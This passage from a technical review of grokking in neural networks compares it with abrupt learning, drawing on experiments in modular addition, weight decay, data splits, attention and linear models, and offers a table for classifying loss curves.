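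They trained simple networks without weight decay on addition modulo 113. With enough data, test accuracy started to rise but stopped when collapse began. With 64-bit arithmetic, collapse came later and test accuracy rose further. With less data, collapse came before test accuracy rose, which looks like ordinary overfitting. When they replaced softmax with StableMax, a function that grows more slowly, the same kind of network grokked without weight decay, even though its weight norm increased substantially.

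Collapse explains why learning stops, but not why generalisation comes late when learning continues. Prieto and colleagues attribute this delay to the direction of the gradient. Once every training answer is correct, the easiest way to lower the loss is to multiply all the scores by a constant greater than 1. Doubling them turns a margin of 5 into 10 and cuts the loss by a factor of about 150 without changing any answer. They found that after memorisation the gradient lies largely in this direction, which usually means making the existing weights larger. When they removed that part of the gradient from each step, the networks generalised quickly, without a long period of overfitting. Weight decay also opposes this growth, so the result is consistent with circuit efficiency.

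StableMax changes the loss function as well as the rounding. To test the effect of rounding alone, Barron and colleagues kept the ordinary loss but rewrote its calculation so that the small number is not rounded away. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, this made grokking faster in all five runs and raised average test accuracy from 94% to 100%. It also removed the spikes in training loss that often accompany grokking. The spikes arise because Adam's record of recent gradient sizes shrinks while gradients are rounded to zero, so its steps are far too large when the gradients become nonzero again.

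Rounding errors did the most damage on a different task trained without weight decay, adding two squares modulo 97. With the standard calculation, test accuracy reached 61% and then fell to 23% at a spike. With the corrected calculation, it kept rising to 85%. Rounding errors can slow, reverse or prevent generalisation. But networks with exact gradients still grok, so rounding is not the basic reason for the delay.

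### A minimum wait set by weight decay

Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, derived a lower bound on the wait. They assume that the feed-forward layers can memorise only while their weight norm is above some threshold r, and that after memorisation weight decay is all that shrinks it. If the squared norm falls by a fraction λ at each step, the number of steps is at least

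$$\frac{2}{\lambda}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{norm after memorising}}{r}\right)$$

Halving the weight decay doubles this minimum, in line with earlier experiments in which the delay was inversely proportional to weight decay.

The actual wait can be much longer than the bound. With the settings used by Nanda and colleagues, weight decay multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step, which alone would halve the norm in about 700 steps, but circuit formation took 8,000 steps. Unless the norm has to fall to a tiny fraction of its peak, most of that wait must have another cause, such as gradients that keep rebuilding the memorised solution or the time it takes to learn the rule.

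Hidajat and colleagues also argue that memorisation leaves attention with little training signal. They prove that the gradient on each attention score is at most proportional to the square root of the training loss, so when the loss falls by a factor of 10,000, this limit falls by a factor of 100. In their experiments on addition modulo 113, the attention gradient dropped by orders of magnitude after memorisation, and attention settled on the two input numbers before test accuracy rose. Adding a penalty that pulled attention towards those numbers made grokking happen sooner, and the delay was roughly inversely proportional to the penalty's strength.

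This resembles the moving-window experiments, in which better attention shortened the plateau of abrupt learning. But attention cannot explain the delay in grokking in general, because networks without attention grok too. Manir and Rupa measured an average delay of 50,800 steps for a transformer and 45,600 for a network without attention, each with settings chosen to suit it. Hidajat and colleagues also found that correct attention was not sufficient. When they fixed it on the right tokens but left the weight norm uncontrolled, the network generalised only partly.

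### Weights that fit one half of the data

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) describes the delay geometrically. One region contains all the weight settings that give a low loss on the training data, and another contains all those that give a low loss on the validation data. There can be no delay if the two regions coincide, but if they overlap only partly, training can enter the first region outside the overlap and reach the overlap much later.

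Tian and colleagues used this account to predict a case in which grokking should disappear. Because a + b equals b + a, each pair of different numbers (a, b) has a mirror image (b, a) with the same sum. An ordinary random split often puts one in the training set and the other in the validation set. They instead kept mirror images together, for addition modulo 97 with half the pairs in training, and changed nothing else. Validation accuracy stayed low in all ten runs. Grokking gradually returned as they separated more of the mirror images.

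The result shows that the number of training examples does not by itself decide whether a network groks. An ordinary random half of the table contains about 3,540 different sums, counting mirror images as one, but the special split contains only about 2,380. The critical dataset size may therefore depend on how many distinct facts the data contain, which would make the result compatible with circuit efficiency. The special split also produced loss spikes and a weak concentration on certain frequencies, so neither sign guarantees that a network will generalise.

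Misalignment is less convincing as the root cause of grokking, because any network with a low training loss and a high validation loss is, by definition, inside the region of low training loss and outside the region of low validation loss. Misalignment helps predict which data splits permit grokking, but the time needed to reach the overlap between the two regions still depends on what moves the weights, such as weight decay.

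### Two reasons for a small gradient

The gradient for a weight depends both on the network's errors and on that weight's effect on the output. In abrupt learning, the errors are large throughout the plateau. But while other necessary parts are missing, the weight's effect is tiny or cancels out across examples, as it does near a saddle point.

In grokking, the errors on the training examples have almost vanished before the model generalises. Part of the rule might already be able to improve the answers to unseen pairs, but those pairs contribute nothing to the gradient. Further progress depends on the small remaining signal from the training pairs, much of which only enlarges the scores, together with weight decay or a slow change of features. This is why stronger weight decay can speed up grokking, whereas the moving-window model escaped its plateau without weight decay.

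One network may face both obstacles. Nanda and colleagues suggest that any circuit with several steps is hard to start learning because the steps depend on each other. If the modular-addition rule forms slowly for that reason, memorisation can remove the training error before the rule's parts work together. This would explain the slow learning that circuit efficiency assumes, but none of these experiments has tested the explanation by supplying one part of the rule at a time, as the clamping experiments did for induction heads.

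## When the same task gives a joint drop and when it gives grokking

If memorising can remove the training error before a rule's parts work together, the amount of training data should help decide whether a task gives a joint drop or grokking. Until the parts work together, the training loss stays high unless the model can memorise its examples. Nanda and colleagues tested this by training the same kinds of network on plentiful and on scarce data.

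### Plentiful and scarce data

In one task, a one-layer transformer reads two random five-digit numbers and writes their sum. When it trained on new pairs at every step, training and test loss coincided and fell in several drops, because the model learned different digits at different times. The loss on one digit began to fall around step 150 and the loss on another around step 270. The average loss did not show the later drop, which overlapped with the end of the earlier one.

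The researchers then trained on only 700 fixed pairs, with weight decay. The training loss fell early, while the test loss stayed high and dropped sharply later. They found 700 by trial. With too few pairs the model only memorised, and with plenty it generalised without a delay. There are about 10 billion possible pairs, so the model cannot have succeeded by filling gaps in a nearly complete table, as it might in modular addition, where training covers a large share of the table.

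Two other tasks also produced joint drops with fresh data and grokking with a limited dataset and weight decay. In one, a two-layer transformer reads random tokens in which one stretch occurs twice, and has to predict the repeat, which an induction head can do. In the other, the model reads a sequence of numbers below 20, exactly one of which is 10 or more, and has to name that number at the end.

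For modular addition, they varied the size of the table as well as the share of it they used for training:

| Modulus | Training pairs | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 843 (30%) | 1 | Never generalised |
| 53 | 843 (30%) | 5 | Grokking |
| 113 | 1,277 to 2,554 (10 to 20%) | 1 | No generalisation in 40,000 epochs |
| 113 | 3,831 to 6,385 (30 to 50%) | 1 | Grokking |
| 113 | 7,661 or more (60% and up) | 1 | Generalised at once |
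| 401 | 8,040 to 16,080 (5 to 10%) | 1 | Never generalised |
| 401 | 32,160 (20%) | 1 | Generalised at once |
| 401 | 48,240 (30%) | 0.3 to 8 | Generalised at once |

No single number of examples separates the outcomes. With modulus 401, 16,080 pairs were too few, although 3,831 were enough with modulus 113.

Nanda and colleagues also examined the finished networks trained on 40 to 90% of the pairs modulo 113. All of them used the angle-based rule, whether they had grokked or generalised at once. In the network trained on 80% of the pairs, the expected waves explained only 64% of the variation in its scores, compared with over 90% in the others. This is good evidence that a joint drop and grokking can end in the same solution, but weaker evidence about whether the networks reached it by the same route.

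### Cost and speed

The usual explanation for the crossover is circuit efficiency, meaning that memorising a larger dataset takes a larger weight norm but implementing the rule does not. The results for modulus 53 fit this account. Memorising 843 pairs takes only a small weight norm, so the network needed stronger weight decay to switch to the rule.

Whether the rule is more efficient than memorising affects where training ends, but does not determine whether there is a delay. A delay also requires the network to fit its training pairs before it learns the rule. Grokking therefore needs a dataset large enough to make the rule more efficient than memorising, but small enough that the network still finishes memorising first. With modulus 401, any dataset sizes that meet both conditions must lie between 10% and 20% of the table, and nobody trained a network in that range.

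In the runs modulo 113, the training loss fell below one millionth almost immediately at every dataset size, but the test loss fell below that level sooner when the dataset was larger. The extra data must therefore have shortened the delay by helping the model learn the rule faster, rather than by slowing memorisation.

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, explain why with a toy model of ordinary addition. The model gives each number a vector, adds the two vectors and passes the result to a decoder network. Suppose it has learned that 6 + 8 = 14, and that its vectors satisfy

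$$\mathbf{E}_5+\mathbf{E}_9=\mathbf{E}_6+\mathbf{E}_8$$

The decoder then receives the same input for 5 + 9 and outputs 14, even if that sum was not in the training set. Training on pairs with equal sums moves the vectors into this arrangement. In a simplified version of the theory, the number of steps this takes is proportional to 1/λ, where λ depends on which pairs are in the training set. For the numbers 0 to 9, λ was usually zero when the training set contained less than about 40% of the sums, and above that it grew with the size of the set.

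The same dataset can also give either curve. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues kept the data fixed, varied the decoder's step size and weight decay, and recorded when training and validation accuracy each reached 90%. Some settings produced "comprehension", in which both reached that level early, and others produced grokking, memorisation alone, or no learning at all. Training the decoder quickly while the vectors changed slowly led to memorisation. Tian and colleagues cite a related result in which experimenters induced grokking on images of handwritten digits by using only 1,000 training images and multiplying the initial weights by 9.

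Model size may matter for similar reasons. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) investigates whether the measured speeds of memorising and generalising predict the size at which grokking begins. It cites a 2017 finding that enlarging a network speeds up fitting noisy data more than fitting real data. If that holds for modular arithmetic, a larger model should memorise even faster relative to how fast it generalises.

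### Where the two views conflict

The experiments with scarce data suggest that grokking is an ordinary sudden improvement that occurs with limited data and regularisation such as weight decay. On this view, the joint drop is the basic event, and memorisation only removes it from the training curve.

Gopalani and Hu keep the two effects apart, and Baherwani and colleagues write that "abrupt learning is distinct from grokking".

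The papers agree on how to label the curves. Nanda and colleagues also say that online addition does not grok, because its training and test losses coincide. The thesis is about causes, and neither Gopalani and Hu nor Baherwani and colleagues test whether a network that groks a rule on scarce data would also learn it suddenly on fresh data.

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give evidence of a similarity between joint drops and grokking that does not depend on memorising. They trained transformers on ten tasks without repeating an example, and many of the loss curves had a slow phase followed by a fast one. In binary addition, a linear classifier could predict the carry bits from the hidden states before the loss began to fall. Removing that information cut test accuracy by 41 percentage points for 16-bit numbers and by 75 for 64-bit numbers.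 So a necessary part of a solution can form while training loss is still high, much as the modular-addition rule forms while training loss is already low. The removal test shows that the model uses the carry bits, but not that learning them early caused the loss to fall.

The thesis's claim that all three ingredients are necessary conflicts with other evidence. Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking needs both regularisation and limited data, but it occurred without weight decay in the original division run and in experiments by Kumar and colleagues. The kind of regularisation also matters, since a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not produce grokking in modular addition at any of the three strengths tested. Nanda and colleagues suspect that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, whereas the angle-based rule needs many.

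Limited data is better supported as a condition for grokking, since the experiments by Kumar and colleagues also needed it. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) concludes that no unified explanation of grokking exists yet.

### A fixed dataset with a joint drop

A fixed dataset does not guarantee grokking. In the induction-head task of Singh and colleagues, the model trained on 78,400 different sequences and saw each one about 13 times in a standard run of about a million sequences. Its training and test losses still fell together.

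Memorising was difficult in this task because the same images appeared with many combinations of labels and in either order, so knowing an image did not reveal its label. The model would have had to store an answer for each whole sequence. The result fits the thesis that a joint drop occurs when memorising is slow or difficult. It also shows that training on a fixed dataset is not enough to produce grokking.

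The thesis makes a prediction that one could test here. With C characters and L labels, the number of training sequences is

$$1.6\,C(C-1)\,L(L-1)$$

The default settings were C = 50 and L = 5. Cutting C to 10 would leave 2,880 sequences, which a small transformer might well memorise. With suitable weight decay, some reduction like this should turn the joint drop into grokking. Singh and colleagues only increased C and L, to see what delays induction heads.

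### Fresh sequences that a model can still memorise

In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) gave each of K items a permanent label, +1 or −1. Each training sequence was new and contained 100 items with their labels, followed by one of those items again without its label. The model could get the missing label by memorising all K labels or by looking it up in the context.

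When K was well below about 10,000, the one-layer transformer memorised the labels and never learned to look them up. When K was well above that, its loss stayed on a plateau until it suddenly learned the lookup, which also worked for new items. Near the threshold, runs with the same K could have either outcome, depending on their random initialisation.

To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy wrote down a simplified model with a network that memorises and an attention head that looks up labels. If β is the strength of matching and w the strength of copying, then early in training

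$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta}-c_2w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}$$

Here N is the number of items in the context, and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1. Matching and copying speed each other up, which produces a plateau and then a jump. The factor c₁ is the average probability that the memorising network gives to the wrong label. It starts near one half and shrinks as that network learns. Because c₁ multiplies both equations, memorising slows learning of the lookup and can stop it altogether.

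The time needed to memorise grew as K to the power 0.7, while the time needed to learn the lookup was proportional to N. The theory therefore predicts that the threshold in K grows as N to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and the measured exponent was 1.41. The memorising network's speed was measured on datasets of 500 to 50,000 items, and it had enough capacity for every size in that range, so the outcome depended on speed rather than capacity.

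These results support an important part of the thesis, since the amount of material to memorise determines whether a suddenly learned skill develops early enough to reduce the training loss. But extra data slowed memorisation here, whereas in modular addition it helped models learn the rule sooner. The runs that memorised first also did not grok. They had almost no weight decay, so there was little to push them towards the lookup after they had memorised the data.

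Nguyen and Reddy applied stronger weight decay to the attention head alone. The model learned the lookup first, slowly memorised the labels, and then lost the lookup. This reverses the order of grokking. Applying the stronger decay to the memorising network instead would test whether the model can learn the lookup late.

### Linear models

Some linear models grok too. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) cites exact solutions for grokking in linear networks, and Tian and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Xu, Vardi and Safran of grokking in ridge regression. Ridge regression is linear regression with weight decay, so it has no circuit whose parts must come to work together.

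A model with two weights shows how a delay can arise. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the correct answer is x₁, so the weights should be 1 and 0. Suppose x₂ is a rare feature that is zero in every example of a small training set, while x₁ is 1 or −1. With half the squared error as the loss and a weight decay of 0.01, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=(1-w_1)-0.01\,w_1, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=-0.01\,w_2$$

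Suppose w₁ starts at 0 and w₂ at 10, and an answer counts as correct if it is within 0.1 of the target. All training answers are correct after 2.4 time units. On test examples where x₂ is also 1 or −1, accuracy is zero until about time 450 and reaches 100% by about time 471. Yet from the start, w₂ shrinks at a steady rate and the test loss halves roughly every 35 time units.

Limited data and weight decay are enough to produce this late jump in accuracy, and nothing inside the model changes suddenly. The thesis therefore cannot explain everything researchers call grokking. It may still explain cases where the test loss itself stays flat and then falls fast, as in the modular-addition transformer.

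The noisy networks in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* are a less clear counterexample. Their layers multiply one another, so their parts do interact. The networks first settle on the best fit that uses one direction in the data, then jump to a fit that uses two. The gap between training and test error appeared only when data were sparse, which partly matches the thesis. The paper suggests that "grokking" may cover several phenomena with different mechanisms.

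### The split in which validation never recovers

Tian and colleagues prevented grokking just by keeping a + b and b + a in the same half of the data. This looks like a serious problem for the thesis, because all three ingredients seem to be present.

The result is less surprising when we count distinct sums, because the special split covers half of them. A random split would cover as many with only about 29% of the table, since 1 − (1 − 0.29)² is about 0.5. With modulus 113, Nanda and colleagues found grokking at 30% and none at 20%, and their smaller table needed stronger weight decay. The special split may therefore have slightly too little data for grokking.

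Grokking returned gradually as Tian and colleagues reduced the share of mirror images kept together towards 70%, which fits this estimate. At 70%, training covers about 65% of the distinct sums, the same as a random split that uses 41% of the table for training.

Ordinary splits also make validation easier. When half the table is in the training set, about half of the validation sums have their mirror image there (b + a for a + b). A network can answer those by learning only that order does not matter. The special split removes this help, but that alone does not always prevent grokking. In the toy model by Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, a + b and b + a are the same example, and the model still generalised, sometimes late, when it had enough data. The obvious next experiment is to keep mirror images together and enlarge the training set.

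The range that produces grokking can also be easy to miss. In another experiment, Tian and colleagues used powers modulo 1997 and raised the limit on the input numbers step by step, trying many step sizes and weight decays at each limit. As the data grew, settings that led only to memorisation disappeared, and settings in which both accuracies rose together became more common. No setting in this series produced grokking.

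### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

In language-model pretraining, the overall training loss never comes close to zero, so it cannot show whether a model has already fitted the examples that need a particular skill. Finding out requires comparing the loss on training passages that need the skill with the loss on similar new passages. If both stay high until the skill appears, the model shows abrupt learning. If the loss is already low on the training passages but still high on the new ones, the model is grokking, even though the total loss remains high.

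Baherwani and colleagues do not claim that the copying and list-continuation skills they tracked in Pythia involved grokking. They used prompts to find when each skill appeared, but did not compare results on seen and unseen text. The attention transplants support calling this abrupt learning, since a missing attention pattern was delaying the skill. A skill that depends on a small set of often-repeated documents would be a better candidate for grokking.

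The reinforcement-learning examples are easier to classify. The late rise in the puzzle experiment by Sun and colleagues was abrupt learning, because the model was still failing on its training problems before the rise. In grokking, a model solves nearly all of its training problems while failing on new ones, and improves on the new ones much later.

Some uses of the word "grokking" are harder to classify. *When Data Falls Short* cites work on networks that learn to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead them, long after fitting the training data. The delay resembles grokking, but the networks improve late in robustness rather than in accuracy on ordinary test examples. The same paper lists the Fourier gap among explanations of grokking, although Barak and colleagues mostly studied it in networks trained on fresh data.

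### How to classify a new curve

The training and test loss curves are enough to tell a joint drop from grokking. Explaining why the improvement came late requires more training runs, each repeated from several random initializations.

| Test | Result | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Plot training and test loss | Both stay high, then fall together | Abrupt learning |
| | Training loss is near zero, and test loss falls much later | Grokking |
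| | Training loss is stuck partway, with test loss higher still | Abrupt learning with a generalisation gap |
| Train on fresh examples | A plateau and a joint drop | The model learns the rule suddenly even when it cannot memorise |
| | A smooth fall | Missing data probably caused the delay |
| Change the dataset size | With more data, the delay shrinks and then disappears | Memorising had been finishing before the rule |
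| | A joint drop at every size that works | Memorising probably plays little part |
| Change the weight decay | More of it shortens the wait after fitting | Weight decay helps to replace the memorised solution |
| | Little effect | Something else, such as slow feature learning, sets the pace |
| Supply the correct attention pattern throughout training | The wait disappears | Learning attention was the bottleneck |
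| | Test loss still falls late | Another part, or the memorised solution, is holding the model back |

The plots should show both loss and accuracy on a linear rather than logarithmic time axis. Plotting each part of the output separately also helps, because in five-digit addition one of the drops was not visible in the average loss.

Fresh data must leave the model nothing useful to memorise. Nguyen and Reddy drew new sequences at every step, but their model could still memorise the labels until they also replaced the items. Anyone varying the size of a fixed dataset should count distinct facts and otherwise keep the split the same. It also helps to check whether the training or test curve moves, because the delay between them can close when the model memorises more slowly or when it learns the rule faster.

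Weight decay is best varied in both directions. If the model generalises late even without it, weight decay cannot be the only cause.

Better attention shortened the wait both in the moving-window sum and in the grokking experiments by Hidajat and colleagues. So supplying attention identifies a slow part of the model, but it does not distinguish abrupt learning from grokking.
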